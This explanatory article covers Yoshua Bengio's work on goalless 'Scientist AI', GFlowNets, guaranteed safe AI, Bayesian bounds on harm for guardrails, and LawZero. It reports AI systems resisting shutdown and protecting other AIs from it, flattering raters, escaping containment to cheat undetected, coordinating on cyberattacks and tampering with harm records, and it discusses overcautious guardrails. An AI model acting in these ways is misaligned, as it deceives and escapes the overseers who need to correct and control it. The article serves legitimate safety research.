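# Yoshua Bengio's AI safety research: Scientist AI and LawZero

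## 2023: Bengio turns to safety and proposes an AI scientist without goals

Scientist AI is a design for an AI system that explains data and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, published the first version of the idea in May 2023, and in June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. The design responds to a problem with agents, which are systems that choose their outputs to achieve goals. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a capable agent will pursue the goals its designers intended. Bengio suggests that much of what people want from AI, especially scientific understanding, may not need an agent.

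Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. He won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and founded Mila, a nonprofit AI research institute in Montreal. His website describes him as the most-cited living scientist in any field. His career began in 1986, and for most of it he gave little thought to the dangers of his work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about losing control of advanced AI. He followed the argument but did not change his plans. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. His estimate of when AI would reach human level dropped from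 "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He began reading about AI safety and concluded that no one yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he attributed his earlier lack of concern to motivated reasoning, since he had believed what let him continue the work he loved.

### How training can produce goals nobody chose

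Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the network to get better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous amount of human writing. In the second, reinforcement learning, the network produces outputs, a scoring process rewards some of them, and each adjustment makes similar outputs more likely. The scoring process may reward a correct mathematical answer, a task completed with software tools, or a reply that human raters approve of.

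Bengio thinks both stages can produce goals that no designer specified, a result he and his colleagues later named implicit agency. He gives the fuller argument in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). The people who wrote the training text were pursuing goals as they wrote, so a network that reproduces their patterns also reproduces some of those goals, including self-preservation. Reinforcement learning favours whatever raised the score, which can differ from what the designers wanted. For example, raters often prefer a flattering answer to a true one, so the model learns to flatter. Staying in operation and controlling more resources also help with almost any task, so intensive training on a harmless task might still make a system resist being shut down.

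How much each stage contributes is unsettled. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, the interviewer was surprised that Bengio worried so much about pretraining when companies were openly training their models to be agents. Bengio pointed to experiments in which AI systems went against instructions to save other AI systems from shutdown. He said reward-seeking explains that poorly, while protecting one's own kind is very human. This is an inference from behaviour, and Bengio calls his explanations hypotheses. If he is right, leaving out the second stage would not be enough, because a model trained only to imitate human text would still have human goals.

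### Why several theories are safer than one

His alternative starts from Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. A theory, in this setting, is a hypothesis about how the world works that assigns probabilities to observations. Its *prior* is the probability it deserves before the data come in. Its *likelihood* is the probability it gives to the data that did come in. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results for all theories add up to 1, gives the *posterior*, the probability the theory deserves afterwards:

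$$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{theory}) \times P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory})$$

Suppose a laboratory has a new powder and two theories about it. Under theory A, the powder never catches fire when heated; under theory B, it catches fire half the time. A is simpler and has a prior probability of 0.6, against 0.4 for B. Someone heats one sample, and it doesn't catch fire.

| | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
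|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: never ignites | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 75% |
| B: ignites half the time | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 25% |

If the laboratory considers only the best theory when deciding whether to heat a second sample, it will put the risk of fire at zero. Weighting both theories by their probability gives a risk of 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5%, which is high enough to justify having a fire extinguisher ready.

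In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Bengio argues that an ordinarily trained network that fits the data well may implicitly rely on a single explanation, because its training objective does not require it to consider others. More data does not always help. If two quantities rise and fall together, either may cause the other, and only an experiment can show which. An AI that had settled on the wrong explanation would be confidently wrong about what an action would do.

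However, this caution depends on which theories are on the list. If B were missing from the table, the estimated risk would fall back to zero, and nothing would signal the error. Bengio regards such missing theories as the serious danger, whereas a theory that wrongly predicts harm mostly makes the system too careful. In 2024 he used this reasoning to derive a bound on the probability of harm.

### The May 2023 proposal

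In *AI Scientists*, a post of 7 May 2023 that he later revised, Bengio proposes an AI modeled on a theoretical physicist who reads everything and never runs an experiment. The "AI Scientist" is a neural network that generates theories with probabilities approximating the Bayesian posterior. It does not plan or act. It might present its theories in digestible pieces, somewhat like scientific papers, and people would decide what to do with them. Bengio argues that if such a system provides its benefits without acting in the world, nobody has to solve the problem of giving it the right goals first.

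A second network, trained by the first, answers questions. It averages the answer over all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities, which produced the 12.5% above. Bengio named this second network the "AI Agent", and people could use it as one by asking it how to achieve a goal and carrying out the reply, or by feeding it sensor readings and letting its answers steer a machine. Only the network that generates theories is goalless in the strong sense, while the answering network is safe as long as people use it only to get answers. Bengio proposed banning powerful autonomous systems unless someone had proved them safe, and he admitted that a recipe for safe AI would not stop others from building unsafe AI.

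Bengio also wrote that larger networks and longer training would bring the answers ever closer to the Bayesian ones. But rescaling the products requires a sum over every possible theory, and nobody can list them all. He proposed training a network that represents the theories implicitly and produces them one at a time, and his group already had a candidate.

### GFlowNets

A GFlowNet, short for generative flow network, is a neural network trained to sample objects with probability proportional to a given score. Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues introduced the method in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), with Yoshua Bengio as senior author. The network starts with nothing and adds one part at each step until it stops, and the finished object receives a score. The process is like water flowing from the empty start through branching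 pipes. Inflow equals outflow at every junction, and the amount of water leaving at each finished object equals that object's score. Choosing each pipe with probability proportional to its flow therefore leads to each object with probability proportional to its score.

The first version trained the network to balance the flow at each junction. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, replaced this with one condition on a whole path from the empty start $s_0$ to a finished object $x = s_n$:

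$$Z \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) = R(x) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)$$

Here $R(x)$ is the score and $Z$ is the total flow, which equals the sum of all scores. $P_F$ is the probability of each building step. $P_B$ is the probability, given a partly built object, that a particular step came last. Training pushes the squared logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right towards zero.

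Summing the condition over every path that ends in $x$ proves that the network produces $x$ with probability $R(x)/Z$. The left sides sum to $Z$ times the probability of producing $x$. The right sides sum to $R(x)$, because the backward probabilities of all the paths into $x$ sum to 1.

In a simple example, there are two possible objects. The first consists of parts p and q, added in either order, and scores 3. The second is the single part r and scores 1, so $Z$ is 4. If $P_B$ gives the two orders equal odds, the condition for the path that begins with p is 4 × $P_F$(p) = 3 × ½. The network should therefore start with p 37.5% of the time, with q 37.5% of the time and with r 25% of the time. This produces the first object in 75% of samples and the second in 25%, whereas a reward maximiser would produce the first every time because it scores higher. The backward probabilities split the first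 object's score between its two orders. A method that treated the orders as separate objects would count the score of 3 twice and sample the first object 86% of the time.

This becomes Bayesian inference when the objects are theories and the score is prior times likelihood. The two powder theories score 0.6 and 0.2, again three to one, so the network samples them 75% and 25% of the time, which are their posterior probabilities. Training estimates $Z$, the sum of all the theories' scores, so it doesn't have to be computed beforehand. The guarantee assumes that the training error reaches zero on every path, but in a large space training visits only a small fraction of the paths, and the network has to generalise to the rest.

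### From molecules to language models

Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues first tried the method on a four-dimensional grid with high-scoring regions near its 16 corners. The GFlowNet found all of these regions faster than PPO, a common reward-maximising algorithm, and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a sampling method. MCMC moves between neighbouring objects and has difficulty crossing low-scoring regions.

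The researchers then had the GFlowNet assemble drug-like molecules from a space of up to 10<sup>16</sup> states, and scored each molecule by its predicted binding to a particular protein. The dataset used to train the predictor contained 233 molecules that scored above 8. In its best run, the GFlowNet found 2,339, only 39 of which were in that dataset. They covered more than 1,500 distinct chemical scaffolds, compared with fewer than 100 for an MCMC method. The scores were only predictions, and the researchers did not account for toxicity or ease of manufacture, so the result shows more about the GFlowNet's ability to find many varied candidates than about whether those candidates would work as drugs.

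*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022), which Bengio cited in his 2023 post, took a step towards generating theories. It used a GFlowNet to generate graphs whose arrows show which variables depend on which, possibly as cause and effect. The network started with no arrows and added them one at a time, never closing a loop. Each graph's score was its prior probability times the likelihood of the data given that graph. With five variables there are only 29,281 possible graphs, so the exact posterior could be computed, and the GFlowNet's probabilities for individual arrows closely matched it. The GFlowNet was competitive with other methods at both 20 and 50 variables, but its results varied more at 50, partly because the network underfitted.

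Results on real data were more mixed. On measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, the GFlowNet scored 0.541 at recovering the accepted arrows, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1. No other method did much better, with scores from 0.479 to 0.548, and the accepted graph may be incomplete. With data from experiments that disturbed the cells, the GFlowNet's score rose to 0.700, compared with 0.816 for the exact posterior. Deleu and colleagues also found that training became harder as the dataset grew, which is a weakness for a system meant to read the whole scientific literature. Training becomes harder because the posterior narrows to sharp peaks and adding one arrow can change the score enormously.

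In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) applied GFlowNets to text. They first asked a language model for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The original model's answers were heavily skewed. Training it with PPO produced valid numbers but did not remove the skew. GFlowNet training made the distribution almost perfectly even, and its divergence from uniform fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

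Their main use was reasoning. The object was now the chain of reasoning between a question and its answer, and the score was the probability that the language model gave to question, reasoning and answer together. On arithmetic with a simple calculator, they trained a 6-billion-parameter model on sums with three or four numbers, using 50 worked demonstrations and 1,000 further problems with answers, and then tested it on longer sums too:

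| Training method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

PPO had found sequences that earned high scores without using the calculator correctly. On another task, sorting film-review sentences into fact and opinion, the GFlowNet beat supervised training only when labelled data was scarce. With 20 labelled examples, the GFlowNet reached 81.1% accuracy and supervised training reached 69.1%. With 50, supervised training was slightly ahead, at 89.7% to 87.7%.

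None of this work produced a general world model, which would describe how the world behaves well enough to predict the effects of an action. Deleu's network inferred theories from observations, but only about a few dozen variables at most, and researchers could check its results against the exact posterior only for five variables. The language-model work handled far richer material by taking both its prior and its likelihood from a network trained to imitate text. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that their method improves the inference but leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, including its false beliefs. Bengio's AI Scientist would have needed to cover as much as the language-model work while grounding its theories in data as Deleu's network did. In the 2026 version of the design, a component called the Explainer replaces the GFlowNet in proposing explanations.

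## 2024: guaranteed safe AI and a bound on the probability of harm

In 2024 Bengio developed the idea that an AI without goals could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. A guardrail estimates the risk of a proposed output or action and blocks it if the risk is above a set threshold. People could then use an agent they did not fully trust, provided they trusted the guardrail. In May he and 16 co-authors described a framework they named guaranteed safe AI, which sets out what could justify that trust. In August he and six colleagues proved bounds on the probability that an action causes harm.

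### What a guarantee consists of

AI companies judge the safety of a new model mainly by testing it, which can find failures but cannot show that none are left. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of ChatGPT. Testers examined it for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to meet the standard that applies to aircraft and nuclear plants, where the builder has to show beforehand that the risk is low. As a precedent, they cite bridge-building, where about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

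This kind of guarantee needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs. It can leave out many details, but it has to cover every effect that matters for safety. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For a self-driving car, the specification might contain traffic rules and a ban on collisions, and the world model would cover the car, the road, the weather and other drivers. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check its outputs one at a time.

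Each part can be more or less rigorous, and the paper grades them on separate scales:

| Part | Low on the scale | In the middle | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: an opaque simulator learned from data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: people judge safety by intuition | 4: a logical formula that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
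| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or higher. At level 8, the search also gives a figure for how much it has not yet covered, and a level 9 verifier gives a firm upper limit on the probability of failure. Bengio's plan to sample theories with a GFlowNet would produce a level 2 world model, or a level 4 model if it passed further checks.

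Even a valid proof gives a weaker guarantee over longer periods if the model can be wrong. Suppose a verifier has proved a plan safe according to the model, and the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step. Under a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, the probability that the plan is safe in the real world over *n* steps is at least 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. This lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

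David Dalrymple, the paper's joint first author, was then setting up a programme along these lines, Safeguarded AI, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. It aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that understands and reduces the risks of other AI agents. Bengio became the programme's scientific director in August 2024, as ARIA announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency later cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems because frontier AI had advanced faster than it had projected. Since May 2026 the £59 million programme has concentrated on tools for mathematical verification and on cybersecurity, with £22 million going to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure.

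### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Guarantees are easier to prove for software than for the physical world, because a program is already a formal object. Andrew Dickson made this point in a 2024 critique, which Nora Ammann quotes and answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). Ammann co-authored the framework and now directs ARIA's programme. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the onboard code would not make the software fail, but it did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson expects any guarantee about AI in the physical world to apply only to a simplified approximation of it, and only over short periods. Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a similar objection about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the proposed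 proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

The main reply is that a model can be correct without being precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature is below 50 degrees is correct whenever it is, and that may be all a safety proof needs. Ammann applies this to viruses. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in, without simulating a human body. The check would err on the side of safety, rejecting some useful gene therapies. She adds that a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what actually happens and switch to a more cautious backup system when they diverge. If the backup can always recover, the verifier only has to look a few steps ahead, which reduces the accumulation of errors.

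Dalrymple and colleagues propose handling human behaviour by listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the AI to be safe in every case. That could work for a pedestrian near a car. It is much less promising for an AI that talks to people, because the list would include terrible things a person might do after a conversation, and the verifier would have to reject nearly every answer. Ammann accepts that the method is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and similar systems.

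The framework paper also argues that if AI could take control from humans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. To take control, an AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require it to predict the world well. However, such a model might exist only inside an opaque network, where nobody could check it. The paper itself expresses doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and interpretable.

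Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the framework was drafted but was not persuaded. In a comment on Ammann's post, he complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but insist that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when arguing that the work is important. He calls the agenda "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. The critics have the stronger case where people and society are involved, since Ammann's own list of suitable uses leaves out most of what worries people about general-purpose AI.

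Bengio's own branch of the research works with many theories at once, so it doesn't need one model that everyone trusts. It still needs the correct theory to be among them.

### Looking for a plausible theory that predicts harm

In his February 2024 post on a cautious Scientist AI, Bengio proposed that an AI should reject an action if any plausible theory predicts that it would cause major harm. The August paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), states this rule mathematically. It treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and each theory assigns that event a probability. The probability that matters is the one under the true theory, but nobody knows which theory is true.

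The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. A majority vote can approve a disastrous action if the right member is in the minority, whereas the most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk can't be too low. But theories are not equally credible, and some pessimistic ones are absurd. The guardrail therefore selects the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm, and uses that theory's estimate of the risk.

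Here is an invented example. An AI agent at a water-treatment plant proposes switching off the main pump, which will cause a flood if the backup pump fails. The guardrail has three theories about the backup:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of a flood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup works | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| The backup is slow | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| The backup is broken | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

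The posterior-weighted average risk is the sum of the last column, about 0.033. The broken backup has the highest product, so the cautious estimate is 0.6. If the plant allows actions with a risk of up to 5%, a guardrail that uses the average will let the agent switch off the pump, but one that uses the cautious estimate will stop it.

The cautious guardrail also blocks many actions that are nearly safe. Suppose the posteriors are accurate and 100 such decisions come up. In about 95 of them the backup isn't broken, and switching off the pump would carry a risk of at most 1%. In the other five it is broken, and switching off the pump would cause about three floods in total. The guardrail blocks all 100 requests, so the plant gives up about 95 nearly safe actions to prevent about three floods. That may be a good trade if a flood would kill people and a bad one if it would only wet a basement.

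### The proof for independent data

Write $\tau^*$ for the true theory, $\tilde\tau$ for the cautious theory that the guardrail picks, $D$ for the data and $h(\tau)$ for the probability of harm under theory $\tau$. Suppose the true theory already has the highest posterior. Then

$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tau^*)$$

The left inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than the true one. The right inequality holds because $\tilde\tau$ is the theory with the highest product. Dividing both ends by $P(\tau^* \mid D)$ gives $h(\tilde\tau) \ge h(\tau^*)$, so the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

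The true theory's posterior tends to 1 as data accumulate if the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, the theories can be put in a numbered list, and the true theory is on it with a prior above zero. The theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes, and until the true theory takes the lead, the risk estimate can be too low. If the posteriors in the pump example were 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001, the slow backup would have the highest product, and the guardrail would report a risk of 1%. The true risk would be 60% if the backup were broken.

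Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the guardrail could get the exact risk from the leading theory, without searching for a cautious one. The search is useful because nobody can tell when that point has arrived. The algebra behind the bound also shows that the cautious theory's risk estimate is never lower than the leading theory's, whether or not the leading theory is true.

If the true theory is missing from the list, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin, with a system that considers only two theories, that the coin is biased towards heads or that it is equally biased towards tails. As the tosses continue, the system becomes almost certain of one theory, then almost certain of the other, and keeps switching forever.

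### The bound for dependent data

An agent's observations are not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. In that case the true theory may never have the highest posterior, but its posterior is unlikely to fall far below its prior. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the true theory's posterior ever drops below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. If its prior is 10% and $\delta$ is 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that its posterior ever drops below 0.5%.

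The proof shows that 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability never rises on average as new data arrive. The paper compares this number to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 5% chance of rising twentyfold, an investor could buy the stock, wait for that rise and expect to make money.

The guardrail can therefore keep a shortlist that probably includes the truth. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

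$$h(\tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \,\in\, \text{shortlist}} h(\tau)$$

This holds for every action at every moment, so $1-\delta$ is the confidence that the guardrail will never underestimate the risk. In the pump example, setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 removes the broken backup from the shortlist and gives a risk of 1%, while setting it to 0.04 keeps the broken backup and gives 60%. If the three theories began with equal priors, 95% confidence would require an $\alpha$ below 0.05 × ⅓, or about 0.017, so the guardrail would have to use the 60% estimate.

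With a realistic number of theories, the required $\alpha$ becomes extremely small. In his February post, Bengio suggested a prior that halves with every extra bit needed to write a theory down. A theory of just 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, would then have a prior of roughly 10<sup>-30</sup>, and 95% confidence would require an $\alpha$ below about 4 × 10<sup>-32</sup>. The true theory could also be altered by adding a clause in which the next, untried action ends in disaster, and the altered theory would fit all past data equally well. If the clause takes 50 bits, the altered theory's posterior is about 10<sup>-15</sup> of the true theory's, which is still easily enough for the shortlist. A guardrail that followed the theorem exactly would block the action, and probably every other new one.

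Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, but they do not give a limit on how much the guardrail would hamper an agent.

The long shortlist does have one advantage. Suppose the system learns about harm through a recording process, such as a sensor or a human report. The theories "harm is what happens" and "harm is what gets recorded" fit the data equally well as long as the recording works, so ordinary data can't distinguish them. An agent could exploit this by tampering with the records. With a small enough $\alpha$, however, both theories very probably stay on the shortlist. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt.

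### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulation based on the bandit problem, a standard test in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. Each of the ten options had ten visible features that were either on or off. A hidden code of ten binary digits determined which features counted, and an option's average reward was the number of its "on" features that counted. Individual rewards varied randomly around this average. Each of the 1,024 possible codes was a separate theory, and there were few enough theories to calculate the posterior exactly.

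If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set the threshold at the average reward they expected from the best option, so the most rewarding choices were also the most dangerous. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 episodes with several limits on acceptable risk.

For comparison, the experiment included a guardrail that knew the true theory. It almost eliminated explosions when the limit was strict, but not when the limit allowed a 10% risk per step, because taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of an explosion. A limit on the risk of each action therefore guarantees little safety over a long run unless the limit is very low.

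The shortlist guardrail's performance depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did slightly better or slightly worse than averaging over the theories. The simulation violated the assumptions of the proof for independent data, and the guardrail based on that proof was about as overcautious as the shortlist guardrail with a low $\alpha$.

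The formal guarantee did little to help choose a setting for $\alpha$. Each code had a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence required an $\alpha$ below 0.00005, and the theorem gave no guarantee for an $\alpha$ above 1/1,024. The shortlist overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem required, but when $\alpha$ was large, it did so mostly for the safer actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk.

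The simulation also favored averaging because it drew the hidden code from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, which makes the average risk correct in the long run. Extra caution should matter more when the prior is wrong or a theory is missing, but the experiment tested neither case.

### From the bound to a working guardrail

The bounds all assume exact posteriors, but for theories about the real world, Bengio and colleagues can only hope to approximate them with GFlowNets and related methods. They would also need a fast way to find the cautious theory, because the search has to be repeated for every action the agent proposes. Even a single complete theory of the world would be too large to handle, so Bengio suggests in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* working with partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about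 what could go wrong before they do something dangerous.

The mathematics assumes that each theory assigns a probability to harm, but someone still has to define harm in a way that matches what people care about. Labelling enough examples by hand is impractical. Bengio would prefer that the system take a description of harm in ordinary language and assign probabilities to several interpretations of it. An action would then have to be acceptable under every plausible interpretation. Nobody had shown how to do this when the paper appeared.

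Approximation errors could invalidate the guarantee even if the other problems were solved. A neural network's errors are not spread evenly, and an agent that searches hard for rewarding actions may choose those whose risk the network underestimates. The paper leaves open the question of how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find such loopholes.

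## 2025 and 2026: the Scientist AI paper and the growth of LawZero

The 2024 bounds assumed a system with accurate probabilities for theories about the world. In February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and 11 colleagues published a plan for building one in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They describe the parts of Scientist AI, explain why they expect it not to become an agent, and propose three uses for it. Four months later, Bengio launched LawZero to carry out the plan.

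### The three parts of agency

Bengio and colleagues break agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which comes in degrees. Affordances are the actions open to a system, goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others, and intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and reason with it. People with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, can be highly intelligent and have strong wishes, but they have hardly any affordances. A chess program is goal-directed because it plays to win, but its knowledge is limited to chess.

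The central claim is that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances and goals to escape human control. If so, designers can let its intelligence grow as long as they limit the other two. Removing one would be enough in principle, but Scientist AI limits both in case one limit fails. Its affordances are few because it can only return probabilities. Bengio and his coauthors argue that it has no goals because its training measures only how well it explains a fixed set of data, regardless of what its answers might cause in the world.

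Bengio and his co-authors consider a system goal-directed if its training arbitrarily favours one outcome. A network that learns to estimate whether a scan shows a tumour has no goal if its training treats both answers alike, but it has a preference if the developers count one answer double. By this test, a language model that has only learned to reproduce human text has no goals either, yet they warn that such a model could pick up human self-preservation. The test covers only the training objective, and a model can also acquire goals by imitating the people who wrote its training data. Scientist AI would therefore learn to explain why people wrote what they did, rather than to continue their sentences.

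Limiting an AI system's ability to affect the world is hard because people act on its answers. If people trust the system, its forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run that ruins the bank, and a forecast that the bank will survive can save it. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives. Bengio and his colleagues propose asking for the probability that the bank would fail if nobody saw the answer. A second copy of the system would then check whether releasing the answer could do harm.

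Scientist AI would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it hard to sustain a long-term plan. As with the 2023 design, a user could still turn the system into an agent, in this case by feeding the results of each answer into the next question. Bengio and his co-authors accept that technical measures alone cannot prevent such misuse, and also call for laws and treaties.

### A world model and an inference machine

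Scientist AI has two components, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories with probabilities that approximate the Bayesian posterior. Each theory consists of statements linked by cause and effect, written in ordinary or formal language so that people can read it. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories. Bengio's 2023 post described a similar pair of networks, although he called the second one an agent.

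The reason for the split is that describing how something works usually takes much less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, but playing Go well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, became better than any human by practising on games generated from the rules. A world model could likewise generate imaginary situations to train the inference machine, including emergencies that rarely appear in real data. The system would need real observations only to find the right theories.

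Bengio and colleagues infer that more computing power would make Scientist AI more accurate and safer, whereas they expect agents to become more dangerous as they grow more capable. However, extra practice only brings the inference machine closer to what the world model implies. The researchers acknowledge that the approach has generally been less successful when the system has to learn the rules than in Go, where the programmers know them.

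The search for theories may also miss good ones. The paper compares it to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. It proposes giving the system all existing scientific theories as a starting point, so that it at least doesn't overlook ideas people have already had. The paper also acknowledges that nobody had yet tried GFlowNets at anything like this scale.

A theory has to be usable as well as correct. The equations of quantum physics apply to every molecule, but solving them for a large one takes too much computing. The system would therefore use the approximations of chemistry for large molecules and those of biology for living things. Scientists adopted the same approximations for the same reason, so Bengio and his coauthors have some hope that the system's theories would look like human science.

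### Science, guardrails and safer AI

The paper proposes that Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for agents, help scientists, and help researchers find out how to build safer AI.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI can help scientists with experiments without being an agent, because choosing an experiment is a matter of prediction and people can carry it out. A good experiment has a high expected information gain, which is the amount by which its result should reduce uncertainty about the theories being tested.

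The powder from the first section can illustrate this. After one sample failed to ignite, theory A (the powder never ignites) had a probability of 75% and theory B (it ignites half the time) had 25%, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Suppose that B also predicts a 90% chance of fire in pure oxygen and none in nitrogen:

| Next experiment | Chance of fire if A is true | Chance of fire if B is true | Expected information gain |
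|---|---|---|---|
| Heat a sample in nitrogen | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Heat a sample in air | 0 | 50% | 0.29 bits |
| Heat a sample in pure oxygen | 0 | 90% | 0.65 bits |

Testing nitrogen would not help distinguish the theories, because both predict the same result. Testing oxygen would distinguish them best, but it is also the most likely to start a fire. The authors would therefore use a guardrail to check proposed experiments. Since nobody can list every possible experiment, they suggest training a GFlowNet to propose informative ones.

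In safety research, Scientist AI's advantage would be that researchers could trust its answers. If they asked an unreliable agent how to build a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, it might propose code with a hidden back door. They could instead ask Scientist AI whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build it. Bengio and colleagues think humanity might need one to defend itself against a rogue system. So even in 2025 they did not rule out agents as an eventual goal, and by 2026 Bengio was working on agents built from the honest predictor.

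### What the incidents of 2026 added

The 2025 paper's evidence that agents are dangerous came mainly from theory and experiments. In an essay of 11 September 2026, Bengio cited incidents from the previous few months. Agents had broken out of their containment to cheat on tasks while trying to avoid detection, and had coordinated towards goals nobody had set, such as launching cyberattacks.

Bengio still held that imitation and reinforcement learning both produce unwanted goals, and he explained in more detail how reinforcement learning does so. After training, the model keeps behaving as if it were still being rewarded. A larger model trained for longer is also better at finding whatever earns rewards, including ways to deceive human raters. Bengio therefore expects such misbehaviour to become more severe unless companies change how they train their most advanced models.

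The essay also gives a new explanation of why agents cooperate. When agents have overlapping goals, communicating helps each of them, so seeking rewards can be enough to make them cooperate. In the spring, Bengio had blamed imitation of people for AI systems protecting one another from shutdown. If rewards are the cause instead, companies could remove this behavior by changing the later stage of training, without changing pretraining.

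### LawZero's first 18 months

Mila incubated LawZero and became its operating partner. LawZero had more than 15 researchers when it launched on 3 June 2025, according to LawZero (2025). Bengio became president and scientific director, and Sam Ramadori, the chief executive of BrainBox AI, joined as co-president and executive director. The early donors were Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI.

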